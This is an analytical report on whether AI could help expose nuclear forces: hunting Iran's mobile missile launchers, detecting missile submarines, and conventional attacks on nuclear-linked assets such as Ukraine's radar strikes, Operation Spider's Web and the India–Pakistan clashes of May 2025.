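Estimates of Iran's remaining missiles and launchers were still disputed after the ceasefire of 8 April. i24NEWS's *Under the rubble*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that Iran might repair many of its buried launchers. The New Arab's *Battered, not broken* cited American officials who thought Iran might still have access to 60 per cent of its launchers and up to 70 per cent of its missiles. The New York Times published a similar figure for the missiles. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, told the Senate that such reports were "not accurate" but gave no number of his own, according to *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic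 Missile Arsenal* (2026) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. Although it argues for further strikes, the think tank puts Iran's losses at only about half its launchers and a third to a half of its missiles. In November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026), American intelligence estimated with low confidence that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles.

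Nearly all these numbers come from officials of the attacking countries, and no neutral party has counted launchers on the ground. Seven months after the ceasefire, the attackers were still unsure how much of the missile force was left. If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, its chance of destroying all of them would be about one in a million. The comparison is rough because a single surprise strike differs from a 40-day campaign, but the Iran campaign showed no sign of success rates near 95 per cent.

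### What AI did, and why Iran is a poor stand-in

There is very little public evidence about what AI contributed to the hunt for Iran's launchers. This Is Beirut's *Has Iran Been Militarily Exposed?* cites unnamed security experts who say that satellites, airborne sensors and AI-assisted analysis have greatly shortened the time from detection to strike. AI-assisted targeting is now routine in war, so it would be surprising if none had been used. But Hoffmann explains the launcher losses without mentioning AI. He attributes them to Iran's decision to keep missiles in large underground bunkers, to prewar American and Israeli intelligence on bases and dispersal routes, and to drones that were presumably circling overhead, waiting for launchers to come out.

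The drones could circle because Iran's air defences were weak. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) describes Israeli aircraft in the June 2025 war striking launchers as they emerged and blocking the tunnels behind them. By mid-March 2026 the attackers had reportedly destroyed 80 per cent of Iran's air defences. The two militaries had also spent years preparing, and Israel had smuggled attack drones into Iran before the 2025 war.

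Russia and China would be much harder to attack in this way. Chinese air defences are dense enough that they could prevent an intensive hunt for launchers, according to The Maritime Executive's opinion piece *Conflict with Iran Opens a Missile Defense Gap for China*. CSIS adds that air superiority, which lets drones and aircraft linger until a launcher appears, could not be assured in a war with China. Iran may also have made its launchers easier to hunt. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea’s Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) notes that launchers dispersed and camouflaged in the field have historically survived well, even under enemy air superiority. But outsiders don't know how many of Iran's were in the field when the attacks began, so it is hard to know what lessons North Korea might draw for its own.

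The biggest difference is that Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the United States and Israel could keep searching for launchers they had missed. A nuclear-armed state might fire any launchers missed on the first day before the second.

China's mobile missiles could still be vulnerable. CSIS used a model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang to estimate how many of China's mobile intercontinental missiles would survive an American strike that included nuclear weapons. Few would survive in peacetime, when most launchers are in garrisons whose locations are known. On high alert, with the launchers dispersed to underground sites, a larger Chinese force in the 2030s would have at most 22 launchers left, with fewer than 30 working warheads. The result depends heavily on how often American sensors detect the launchers on their way to those sites, which outsiders cannot check. Thirty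 warheads would still be devastating, and CSIS thinks an attack on this scale would use too many of the American warheads needed to deter Russia. But a Chinese commander who believed the model would want to disperse the launchers early, and American satellites would detect them leaving.

### Left of launch

The hunt in Iran was what American officers call a "left of launch" operation, because it came before launch on a timeline that runs from left to right. Interceptors work after launch. Atlantic Council (2017) argued for attacking missiles at their source as well as defending against them. Interceptors are scarce and slow to replace, and destroying a launcher on the ground may save the defender from having to shoot down every missile it would have fired.

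Left-of-launch attacks can target more than launchers. Kemp's *Countering Mobile Missiles*, a paper for the Mitchell Institute, an American air-power think tank, describes mobile missiles as systems that include command links and supply chains as well as vehicles. Kemp favours attacks before and after launch. The campaign in Iran also targeted factories. Cooper said it had damaged or destroyed more than 85 per cent of the industry behind Iran's missiles, drones and naval weapons, and FDD thinks that loss may matter more than the missiles. A later section covers cyberattacks on missile networks, which also count as left of launch.

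AI could help with this kind of operation by combining scattered signs, such as fuel deliveries, radio traffic and vehicle movements, to forecast that a unit is preparing to fire. But acting on such a forecast means striking first, perhaps against a unit that was only training. Attacks on command links can also have effects the attacker doesn't want. Hoffmann thinks the strikes on Iran's command system left small units to fire under authority delegated in advance, sometimes on their own initiative. If a nuclear force responded the same way, officers in the field who could not reach their government could end up deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

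Attacking China's DF-26 missiles before launch would also risk the inadvertent escalation described earlier, because the DF-26 has both nuclear and conventional roles and drones searching for the launchers could not tell which ones carried nuclear warheads.

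## Can AI help find missile submarines?

AI can help a navy find missile submarines, but less than it helps an air force find mobile launchers, because seawater blocks the radar and radio waves that reveal a vehicle on a road. Software already helps sort underwater sound, but it cannot recover a signal that the water has absorbed or increase an underwater drone's battery capacity. The risk from better detection is highest for states with very few missile submarines, such as Britain and India.

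### How navies find submarines now

Satellites can spot a submarine in port or on the surface. Once it dives, hunters rely mainly on sound to find it. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up noise from the submarine's machinery and propeller. This method makes no sound, but it gives the direction of the noise and not its distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo. The submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can hear the echo, so it has a chance to escape.

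*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains why searching the open sea is so slow. Suppose a hunter with a perfect sensor needs T hours to sweep an area once. A submarine moving at random may enter water the hunter has already covered, so the chance of finding it within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/T). That chance is 63 per cent after one full sweep, 95 per cent after three and 99 per cent after more than four, and it never reaches 100 per cent. Real sensors also raise false alarms, which take up the hunter's time.

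Navies have therefore preferred to wait outside a port or at a chokepoint (a narrow passage that submarines have to use) and follow submarines as they pass. The United States was good at this from the 1960s to the 1980s because Soviet submarines were noisy and many had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, as saying "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

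Trailing a submarine by direction alone works if the follower is quieter than its target and fast enough to manoeuvre around it. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China. Boats are now so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. The American navy also has fewer attack submarines, down from 96 in 1985 to about 50 in 2022.

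### What AI adds to sonar

The best case for AI helping to find missile submarines is in sonar. Algorithms already combine acoustic clues from scattered sensors that share data over long-range networks, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, assessed the technologies that people usually cite as threats to missile submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and lasers. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and he called the improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He relied on unclassified research, so a navy's secret system could be better than anything he assessed.

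As a rough calculation, if sound spreads evenly in all directions, its power falls with the square of the distance, so software that could recognise a signal half as strong as before would extend the detection range by about 40 per cent. But Stefanick reports that noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines operate, has been rising by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in power. On the same simple model, a decade's increase would cut the range by about two-thirds. Warming water may also make submarines harder to detect, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found shorter detection ranges in most of the areas it studied.

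More computing power does not solve the problem of false alarms either. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that when false contacts are dense enough, a tracking program can lose the real target even with unlimited computing power. The defender can add false contacts by using decoys. A Russian design bureau advertises a drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 km. Even a loudspeaker playing a recording of a real submarine might fool a hunter in shallow water, where the high frequencies that would expose it fade with distance. An AI classifier trained on such recordings would not necessarily do better.

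### Sensors on the seabed

Fixed sensors placed where submarines have to pass avoid the need to search a whole ocean, but their range is short and depends heavily on conditions. The Miyako Strait, the main way from the East China Sea into the Pacific, is about 250 km wide. Chinese researchers calculated that a large seabed array of the kind the United States and Japan use would detect a slow submarine there at 5 to 63 km and a fast one at 50 to 90 km. A single line across the strait would therefore need between two and 25 arrays to detect a slow submarine. AI can merge the arrays' data and divide up the analysis, but submarines can still reduce the detection range by moving slowly.

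Michael Horowitz has described how sensors in chokepoints could give early warning of passing submarines, but he doubts they would work well enough to track them. He thinks that even tracking British and Chinese submarines, whose chokepoints are known, would take so many sensors that it would need advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. A state whose submarines are being tracked can also attack the sensor network. Cables in a Norwegian undersea surveillance system were found to have been cut in 2021.

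China has the most ambitious public plan. Its "Transparent Ocean" programme would connect seabed arrays, relay buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites to the "Deep Blue Brain", Chinese military writers' name for an AI layer that combines all the data. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz told a US congressional commission in February 2026 that the system was still in research and prototyping. Graham and Singer see more progress in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*. They call an August 2025 exercise near Vladivostok, in which Chinese and Russian forces shared tracks in real time, an early demonstration of a mature, automated system. Sharing tracks is a real achievement, but it does not show that anyone found a quiet submarine that was trying to hide.

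Sensor networks are easier to build and guard near home, so they may protect missile submarines more than they threaten them. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in "bastions", seas near their coasts defended by aircraft, ships and seabed sensors. An American attack submarine that enters a bastion has to search for them while the defender searches for it. If the defender's sensors find intruders at three times the rate at which the intruder finds missile submarines, the intruder has a 75 per cent chance of being found before it finds one. Each extra sensor raises that chance. A missile submarine can also deliberately lead a pursuer over a sensor array whose location it knows.

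### Pimpale's plan for exposing submarines

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a state with a large lead in AI could get round these limits. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of moving submarines, laser satellites would find those that were standing still, and underwater drones would follow each boat once a satellite had located it. Pimpale expects AI to make all this affordable by automating most of the engineering, perhaps by the mid-2030s. (A later section looks at the cost argument.)

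Lower costs would help with coverage. A large constellation could pass over the same water every hour, while a small one might take a day. But more satellites do not make a faint signal stronger, and faint signals are the harder problem for both radar and lasers.

Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so a radar satellite can only look for marks that a submarine leaves on the surface. The marks are fainter when the submarine is deeper and slower, and missile submarines patrol deep and slow. Stefanick finds some evidence that radar can detect these marks in certain conditions, but none that it can reliably search for or track missile submarines in the open ocean. AI could pick out fainter patterns among the waves, but it would also raise more false alarms. Suppose a program checked 50 million square kilometres of ocean, one square kilometre at a time, and wrongly reported a submarine only once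 in a million squares. Each pass would produce 50 false alarms, and hourly passes would produce 1,200 a day.

Lasers can reach into the water, but it weakens them quickly. If clear seawater removes 3 per cent of the light in each metre (a round figure for illustration), a pulse that goes down 100 metres and back keeps about 0.2 per cent of its strength. At 200 metres it keeps about five parts in a million, even if the submarine reflected all of it. Software can average many pulses, but very little light returns from that depth. Pimpale says some lasers can detect submarines down to 200 metres. CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection* attributes the same figure to ALMDS, a US Navy programme designed to find mines from a helicopter, not submarines from orbit. Lasers also need clear skies, and a submarine moving at 10 km/h could travel 240 km during one cloudy day.

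Magnetic sensors face a similar limit. They can detect a submarine's steel hull at about 1 km, but its magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance. Some developers of quantum sensors claim a range of 6 km, where the field is 216 times weaker than at 1 km. In April 2025, Chinese researchers reported a test of a quantum magnetometer carried by an aerial drone. Sanchez concludes that quantum sensors don't address what limits detection, and that lasers and satellites would need advances far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future.

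### Drones that follow submarines

Pimpale's plan depends most on the drones, because a satellite can observe a submarine only briefly. Pimpale thinks the main obstacle is that underwater drones struggle to operate on their own, which AI research could fix. Horowitz thinks the obstacles are size, weight, power and the physics of underwater communication, which better software would do little to change.

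The largest new underwater drones seem to have more endurance than sceptics suggest. China was testing two designs about 40 metres long in the South China Sea in late 2025, with a claimed range of 18,500 km. Horowitz gives ranges of 12,000 km for the American Orca and 1,600 km for the Australian Ghost Shark. At an assumed submarine patrol speed of 10 km/h, the Chinese drones could travel for 77 days, the Orca for 50 and the Ghost Shark for about a week. Missile submarines can stay submerged for months, so on paper the Chinese drones and the Orca might last for much of a patrol. Horowitz warns that it is unclear whether the Chinese drones perform as claimed. A drone that runs a diesel engine to recharge also has to come near the surface and make noise.

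A drone also has to hear its target. Small drones carry small arrays, which are less sensitive, and a passive array gives only a direction. To work out the distance, the drone must either out-manoeuvre the submarine or compare directions with other drones. Stefanick thinks out-manoeuvring it would take more speed and endurance than the submarine has. Radio barely works under water, so drones comparing directions would have to signal by sound, which the submarine might hear, or rise towards the surface and risk losing contact. A drone faces the same problem when it reports the submarine's position to headquarters. AI could help a drone decide when to report and how to regain a lost contact, but it would not make the report silent.

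AI-assisted research might eventually produce better batteries and quieter motors, so Pimpale's claim could still come true after the mid-2030s. The pessimists tend to look further ahead than the sceptics. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian National University assessment by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, considered the period up to the 2050s and warned that submarines might not be able to counter future detection. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, and Sanchez thinks a threat is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Such forecasts also have a poor record. Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015) reported a prediction that new sensors and more computing power were making submarines much easier to detect, but no navy is publicly known to have acquired that ability since.

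### Whose submarines, and where

Cote (2019), in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?*, argues that the answer depends on whose submarines they are, who is hunting them and where. He considers the recurring fear of transparent oceans unfounded, "at least from a US perspective". American boats sail straight into tens of millions of square kilometres of open water, and they are probably the quietest in the world. For these reasons, Snyder and Pelopidas have the stronger position in their dispute with Lieber and Press over American submarines.

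The boat counts in the table are Kristensen and Korda's.

| State | Missile submarines | Other ways to retaliate | What a hunter could exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | Silo missiles, bombers | Very little once a boat has left port |
| Russia | 13 | Silo and mobile missiles, bombers | Ports near American allies |
| China | 6 | Silo and mobile missiles, bombers | Ports near American allies, narrow exits to the Pacific |
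| United Kingdom | 4 | None | Known chokepoints, perhaps only one boat at sea |
| France | 4 | Aircraft with cruise missiles | Few boats |
| India | 3 | Land-based missiles, aircraft | Very few boats |
| Israel | Probably cruise missiles on other submarines | Land-based missiles, aircraft | Few boats |
| North Korea | None operational | Land-based missiles | No protection at sea yet |
| Pakistan | None | Land-based missiles, aircraft | No protection at sea |

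Britain is the most exposed to a breakthrough in detection, although its boats are very hard to find. It has no other nuclear forces until its planned F-35As arrive, and it may have only one boat at sea. The Australian Naval Institute's *US sea-based nuclear deterrent in a new era* calls submarine forces "brittle" because losing a boat, or contact with it, removes all its missiles at once. By the arithmetic used above for launchers, a hunter with an even chance of tracking that one boat would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of tracking eight. France also relies mostly on submarines, but an attacker would have to destroy its nuclear-armed aircraft too. India's submarine force is small, but it would still have its land-based missiles and aircraft.

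How vulnerable China's missile submarines are depends on whether they stay in the South China Sea. The Strategist's *China’s deep difficulty* describes the waters of Southeast Asia as fairly shallow and full of narrow straits. A submarine leaving for the open Pacific has to pass the sonar arrays, while one that stays can rely on Chinese aircraft and seabed sensors for protection. Noise in the deep part of the South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, which makes an intruder's sonar unreliable. But defending these waters ties up ships and aircraft that China would want elsewhere. Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) warned that this would drive a larger conventional build-up, which neighbours could read as a bid for control of the region.

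### When belief matters more than detection

Governments can react to the prospect of submarine detection long before it is possible, and the evidence they have is poor. The Guardian described a steady flow of announcements about new detection technology, much of it speculative and most of it from China. Submarine programmes take decades, so governments have to judge such claims years before anyone can test them. In 2019, the United States expected to spend about $128 billion on its next class of missile submarines.

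Leaders who doubt that their submarines would survive also depend more on land-based weapons. They have more reason to launch on an uncertain missile warning instead of waiting to see whether it is real. Pimpale expects states that fear losing their deterrent to build more weapons and threaten each other's satellites, even before anyone finishes the satellites and drones for hunting submarines.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018) reported that some Chinese strategists thought the United States might be able to destroy China's nuclear forces in a first strike. Horowitz says the Chinese navy acknowledges in internal documents that its crewed submarines are highly vulnerable to American undersea surveillance. Even if an American attack submarine found one Chinese missile submarine by chance and followed it for a week, commanders in Beijing would have to consider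 whether the Americans were following the others too.

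## How can non-nuclear attacks threaten nuclear forces?

A conventional attack can threaten nuclear forces even if the attacker doesn't mean to, because the same satellites, radars, bases and missiles are often used for both conventional and nuclear war. In 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian radar built to detect an American nuclear strike, and a year later they destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Indian missiles hit an air base near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Neither conflict became nuclear. AI seems to have played a small part in both, but it is likely to make such attacks more frequent.

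### How a conventional war could turn nuclear by mistake

The standard account of this danger comes from James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, looked at a war between the United States and either China or Russia that neither side wants to turn nuclear. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, gave a shorter version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

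1. Nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space, for example, and some Chinese missile bases run both nuclear and conventional brigades.
2. Conventional weapons can increasingly reach that equipment. Anti-satellite weapons, accurate long-range missiles and perhaps cyberattacks can damage satellites, radars and transmitters far from the fighting.
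3. All three states appear to plan such attacks, because an opponent that cannot see or communicate is easier to beat.
4. The state under attack cannot tell why the attacker chose those targets, and may take the damage for the opening of a nuclear strike.
5. It reacts by dispersing launchers, raising alert levels or threatening nuclear use. The attacker may then read those steps as preparation for a nuclear attack.

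In a later essay, *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) called the attacks in the third step "incidental". He added that the United States had cut costs after the Cold War by keeping fewer back-up systems for nuclear command, so the loss of any one would matter more.

China and Russia would mainly fear losing their nuclear weapons. An American strike on a radar could look like the start of a disarming attack. So could an American hunt for ordinary attack submarines, because a Chinese admiral could not distinguish it from a hunt for missile submarines. American pilots might also mistake a nuclear-armed missile for its conventional version and destroy it. Acton and his co-authors think Russia might respond in extreme circumstances with a limited nuclear strike to frighten the United States into stopping. They take China's no-first-use pledge more seriously, but note that even if China kept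 to it, American officers might misread the dispersal of its launchers.

The United States has little reason to fear that China or Russia could disarm it, but Acton thinks it could still escalate for two reasons. If China blinded American early-warning satellites to get its conventional missiles past regional defences, Washington might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming, which Acton calls misinterpreted warning. Even if Washington expected no nuclear attack, it might worry that without those satellites it could no longer find and destroy Chinese missiles if the war became nuclear later. It would be under pressure to act while it still could. Acton calls this the damage-limitation window.

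Some readers took the second idea to mean that the United States could disarm China or Russia. Acton has since added a preface denying this. He argues that American leaders plan for such operations, might not grasp how badly they would go, and might be reluctant to lose the option.

States mix nuclear and conventional forces partly to save money. In a 2017 Carnegie volume of Russian and Chinese views, Dvorkin, Topychkanov and colleagues attribute Russia's shared bases to economic and administrative convenience. China may have another reason, since Acton, Li and Zhao suggest that mixing nuclear and conventional missiles helps to deter American attacks on the conventional ones. Beijing might therefore not want to separate them even if it could.

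### What an attack on a satellite reveals

A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that if warning satellites had only a nuclear role, an attack on them would be close to proof of a coming nuclear strike, since an enemy would have no other reason to attack them. But many American warning systems also have a non-nuclear role, it adds. That second role matters a great deal to a president trying to interpret an attack, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

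Suppose that during a conventional war Washington sees a 2 per cent chance that its opponent is preparing a nuclear strike, and that an opponent preparing one would blind the satellites 9 times in 10.

- If the satellites had only a nuclear use, an opponent fighting a purely conventional war would blind them perhaps 1 time in 1,000, by mistake. An attack on them would raise the chance of a coming nuclear strike from 2 per cent to about 95.
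- If the satellites also help to shoot down conventional missiles, that opponent might blind them 3 times in 10. An attack would then raise the chance from 2 per cent to only about 6.

In the example, dual use makes the attack about 16 times more common but much weaker evidence of nuclear intentions. A president who understood this would have good reason to wait, although the risk would still have tripled and fewer sensors would be left to watch for missiles. An adviser who forgot the satellites' conventional role would put the risk at 95 per cent. Acton's main recommendation is therefore that officials and officers learn, before any crisis, that such an attack may have a conventional purpose.

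Acton's argument is a chain of plausible steps that no war between nuclear-armed great powers has tested. Acton, Li and Zhao report that neither the Chinese nor the Russian government generally treats inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. They think this makes such escalation more likely, since leaders who don't believe in innocent mistakes will assume the worst about an ambiguous event. Acton also says that the danger probably exists between any two nuclear-armed states, but that he has not researched how serious it is outside the American–Russian and American–Chinese pairs.

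### What AI adds

AI adds to this danger mainly by helping armed forces attack more targets in less time. Suppose 1 in 100 targets in a conventional campaign also belongs to the enemy's nuclear force. A staff that approves 50 targets a day will hit one of these every two days. If software lets the same staff approve 500 a day, it will hit five a day. The error rate is the same, but the enemy's nuclear commanders get five alarming reports a day and have less time to ask whether the attacker hit nuclear targets on purpose.

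Acton, Li and Zhao expect uncrewed underwater vehicles to add to the danger. Because no crew is at risk, a navy can send them closer to a rival's submarines, and the rival won't know which of its submarines they are following.

Fast targeting can do harm even when every target is correct. In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, Sethi (2026) notes that President Kennedy chose a naval blockade in the Cuban missile crisis because it gave both sides time to find a political solution. She fears that AI-assisted targeting would push leaders to escalate faster than diplomats could calm the crisis.

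Planners could use the same software to reduce the danger. Acton said in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* that he wants someone in the room to point out that an attractive target carries a risk of escalation. A targeting program could do part of that job by flagging every radar, base or relay station known to serve nuclear forces. But it could flag only the sites that planners had entered, and states try to hide some of the sites their nuclear forces use.

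### The attacks on Russia's early-warning radars

On 22 May 2024 Ukraine launched drones at a radar station near Armavir, in southern Russia. The station has two large Voronezh radars, which Russia relies on to detect incoming nuclear missiles. They have a range of about 6,000 km, according to RFE/RL. Satellite images showed serious damage to at least one. *Strike on Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is a Big Deal* (The War Zone, 2024) described it as apparently the first attack of its kind on a site linked to Russia's strategic defence. Days later, drones attacked a similar radar at Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory. Images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar, according to *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024).

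A Ukrainian intelligence source told Reuters that the radars monitored Ukrainian forces in the south. This is partly plausible for the Armavir radar. Central Crimea is roughly 550 km from the station, and at that distance the curve of the Earth hides anything below about 18 km, even allowing for atmospheric bending of radar waves. The radar could therefore see a ballistic missile near the top of its flight but not a drone. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, thinks Ukraine may have wanted to stop the radar from detecting ATACMS, the American-made ballistic missiles Ukraine was firing at Crimea. But those missiles were already getting through with little trouble. The Orsk radar faces Kazakhstan and is too far from Ukraine to help Russian forces there, so attacking it brought no direct military benefit.

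Acton wrote in 2019 that Russian warning radars generally could not detect existing US conventional weapons, but that longer-range missiles might change this. The war in Ukraine made detection possible without longer ranges, because ATACMS were launched from sites within view of the warning radar at Armavir. The radar kept its nuclear purpose but gained a conventional role that made it worth attacking.

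The Washington Post reported at the time that American officials had told Ukraine they were worried about the attacks. Acton thinks that Russia's remaining sensors probably kept its warning system working nearly as well as before, but that Moscow had no reason to assume the attacks were over. If Russia doubted its radars, it might be quicker to launch on a false alarm. It might also suspect that Washington had ordered the attacks to prepare for a nuclear war. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated publicly that the Americans had known about the operation or even directed it.

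Russia did very little in public. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned on 3 June of an "asymmetrical response" and accused the United States of irresponsibility. Acton suspects that embarrassment kept Moscow quiet. Russia's nuclear doctrine already allowed nuclear use in response to a conventional attack on its nuclear command system, which had arguably just happened. Acton thought such a response very unlikely because it would have been grossly disproportionate, but he expected Russia to consider nuclear threats or a higher alert level. He also noted that the first Trump administration had explicitly threatened nuclear use if anyone attacked the equivalent American radars, and that the Biden administration had not ruled it out.

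### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases, in an operation it called Spider's Web. The four bases hit were between 500 and 4,300 km from Ukraine, according to *Ukraine Attacks Strategic Bomber Bases in Russia* (Lorenz and Piotrowski, 2025). An attack on a fifth base, Ukrainka, failed when the lorry carrying the drones exploded.

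Estimates of the damage vary widely:

- The security service claimed 41 aircraft, and CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* repeats a figure of more than 40. Ukraine's own General Staff later confirmed only 11 destroyed bombers, according to Lorenz and Piotrowski.
- The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports 15 losses visible from satellites and up to 23 on drone footage.
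- OSW, a Polish research institute, confirms 12 bombers destroyed or damaged, plus a transport aircraft.
- Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, counts seven Tu-95MS long-range bombers, four Tu-22M3 medium-range bombers and one transport aircraft destroyed. American officials told Reuters "around 10".

Counts that include damaged aircraft are higher, but the analysts who worked from images still support a figure of about a dozen bombers, not 40. Liang's figure of seven Tu-95MS also matches the drop in Kristensen and Korda's count of Russian strategic bombers. Ukraine said it had hit 34 per cent of the aircraft that carry Russia's strategic cruise missiles. OSW estimates that Russia lost nearly 10 per cent of its bomber force's striking power. Russia no longer makes the Tu-95 or the Tu-22M3, so it cannot easily replace them.

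CSIS prices the drones at $600 to $1,000 each, so the 117 cost at most about $117,000. The full operation cost far more, because Ukraine planned it for 18 months and smuggled people and equipment into Russia. CEPA's *Ukraine Attack the Spider’s Web Still Needs Humans* adds that Russian air defences had sharply reduced the success rate of the larger drones Ukraine flew from its own territory. Hiding small drones near their targets avoided most of those defences.

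### What AI did in the attack

Commentators disagree about how much AI the drones used. OSW says they had an AI-based guidance system, took off autonomously and were the first weapons of this type in mass use. CEPA finds no direct evidence of AI guidance, though it thinks software may have helped in the last seconds of flight. CSIS thinks AI probably helped with targeting, but says nobody has publicly confirmed that any drone chose or struck its target by itself.

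CEPA and CSIS both report that operators in Ukraine controlled the drones through the Russian mobile phone network. An open-source autopilot, popular with hobbyists, kept each drone stable and on course when the signal lagged or dropped. This is an older kind of automation that does not learn from data. The most likely use of modern AI was in preparation. According to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025), reports suggest that planners trained software on old bombers in museums to recognise the points where a small charge does the most damage.

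Chernavskikh and Palayer call Ukraine's drones "AI-enabled" in their SIPRI paper. The label may be accurate for Spider's Web, but it does little to explain why the attack worked. CSIS credits organisation, reconnaissance and logistics. Neither Liang nor Acton mentions AI in connection with the 2024 radar strikes.

AI would matter more in a repeat of Spider's Web, because armed forces that have studied the attack will try to jam or switch off mobile networks around their bases, making remotely piloted drones useless. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* notes that AI and autonomy become vital for Ukrainian drones wherever jamming cuts the link to the operator. A drone that can recognise a bomber without help does not need the network, but without a connection it cannot receive an order to turn back if leaders change their minds during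 the attack.

The day after the operation, General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, said Americans might look at it and wonder what they would do if someone did the same to them. Michael Horowitz, in *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web Shows Future of Drone Warfare*, says almost any state or militant group could now make precise strikes at low cost. This adds the problem of identifying the attacker, which Acton's argument largely leaves out. If drones from an unknown source burn nuclear bombers on a runway during a crisis between India and Pakistan, or China and the United States, their owner will have to decide quickly whom to blame.

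Russia answered Spider's Web with conventional weapons. It launched record numbers of drones and missiles at Ukraine, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why U.S. should be worried about Ukrainian attack on Russian warplanes* (2025). Russia did not change its position in the peace talks, and there is no public evidence that it raised its nuclear alert level.

### Drones in Russia's nuclear doctrine

On 19 November 2024, between the radar strikes and Spider's Web, Putin approved revised conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is reliable information that aircraft, missiles or drones have been launched in a massed attack and are crossing Russia's border. The earlier version referred only to ballistic missiles. The new version keeps the condition that seems to cover the radars, an attack on critical sites that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. It also treats an attack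 by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state supports it, which plainly describes how Russia sees Ukraine and the United States.

Ukraine's actions only partly match the literal wording of the new conditions. Ukraine sent large numbers of drones across the border both before and after Spider's Web, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The Spider's Web drones took off inside Russia, so they did not fly across the border. They destroyed nuclear-capable aircraft but did not disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate, because nearly nine-tenths of its deployed warheads are on land-based and submarine missiles.

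The doctrine therefore works as a warning and leaves Putin to decide what to do. Acton advised taking the earlier version seriously, not literally, and that still seems right. But a vague threshold can also cause inadvertent escalation. Ukraine, or a state with far more drones, cannot know from the doctrine how many aircraft it could destroy before Russia changed its response.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

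India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days in May 2025 with missiles, aircraft and more drones than either had used against the other before. The fighting followed an attack on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as militant camps, and Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian aircraft. Over the next two days both sides sent drones across the border, and India said it had knocked out an air-defence radar at Lahore.

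The most dangerous strikes came on 10 May, when India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases. It later listed 11 bases, and satellite images showed damage at several of them. Three of them mattered for nuclear reasons:

- Nur Khan, in the garrison city of Rawalpindi, is close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons.
- Sargodha probably houses aircraft with a nuclear role. Analysts suspect that Pakistan also stores warheads in the nearby Kirana Hills, which India's air force denied having hit.
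- Rafiqui may also house nuclear-capable aircraft.

Pakistan fired back at Indian bases the same day, and India acknowledged limited damage at some of them.

Both governments have made claims about AI in this fighting that no outsider has checked. India says Akashteer, a network that links radars and guns, helped stop Pakistani drones and missiles. Many reports describe the network as AI-enabled. An Indian general said later in 2025 that the army had used home-grown AI to sort electronic intelligence and build a common picture of the battlefield. Pakistan's air force stressed how well it had connected its fighters, radars and electronic warfare, but said less about AI. India also used Israeli-made Harop drones, which loiter over an area and can home in on a radar's signal by themselves. Like the autopilot in Ukraine's drones, that ability is older than the current generation of AI.

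Nuclear signals began on the last day. Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the arsenal. Within hours the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said no meeting had taken place or was planned. Whether this was confusion or a threat quickly retracted, India and the United States heard both statements. A ceasefire took effect that afternoon after American mediation. Two days later India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said India would not give in to "nuclear blackmail".

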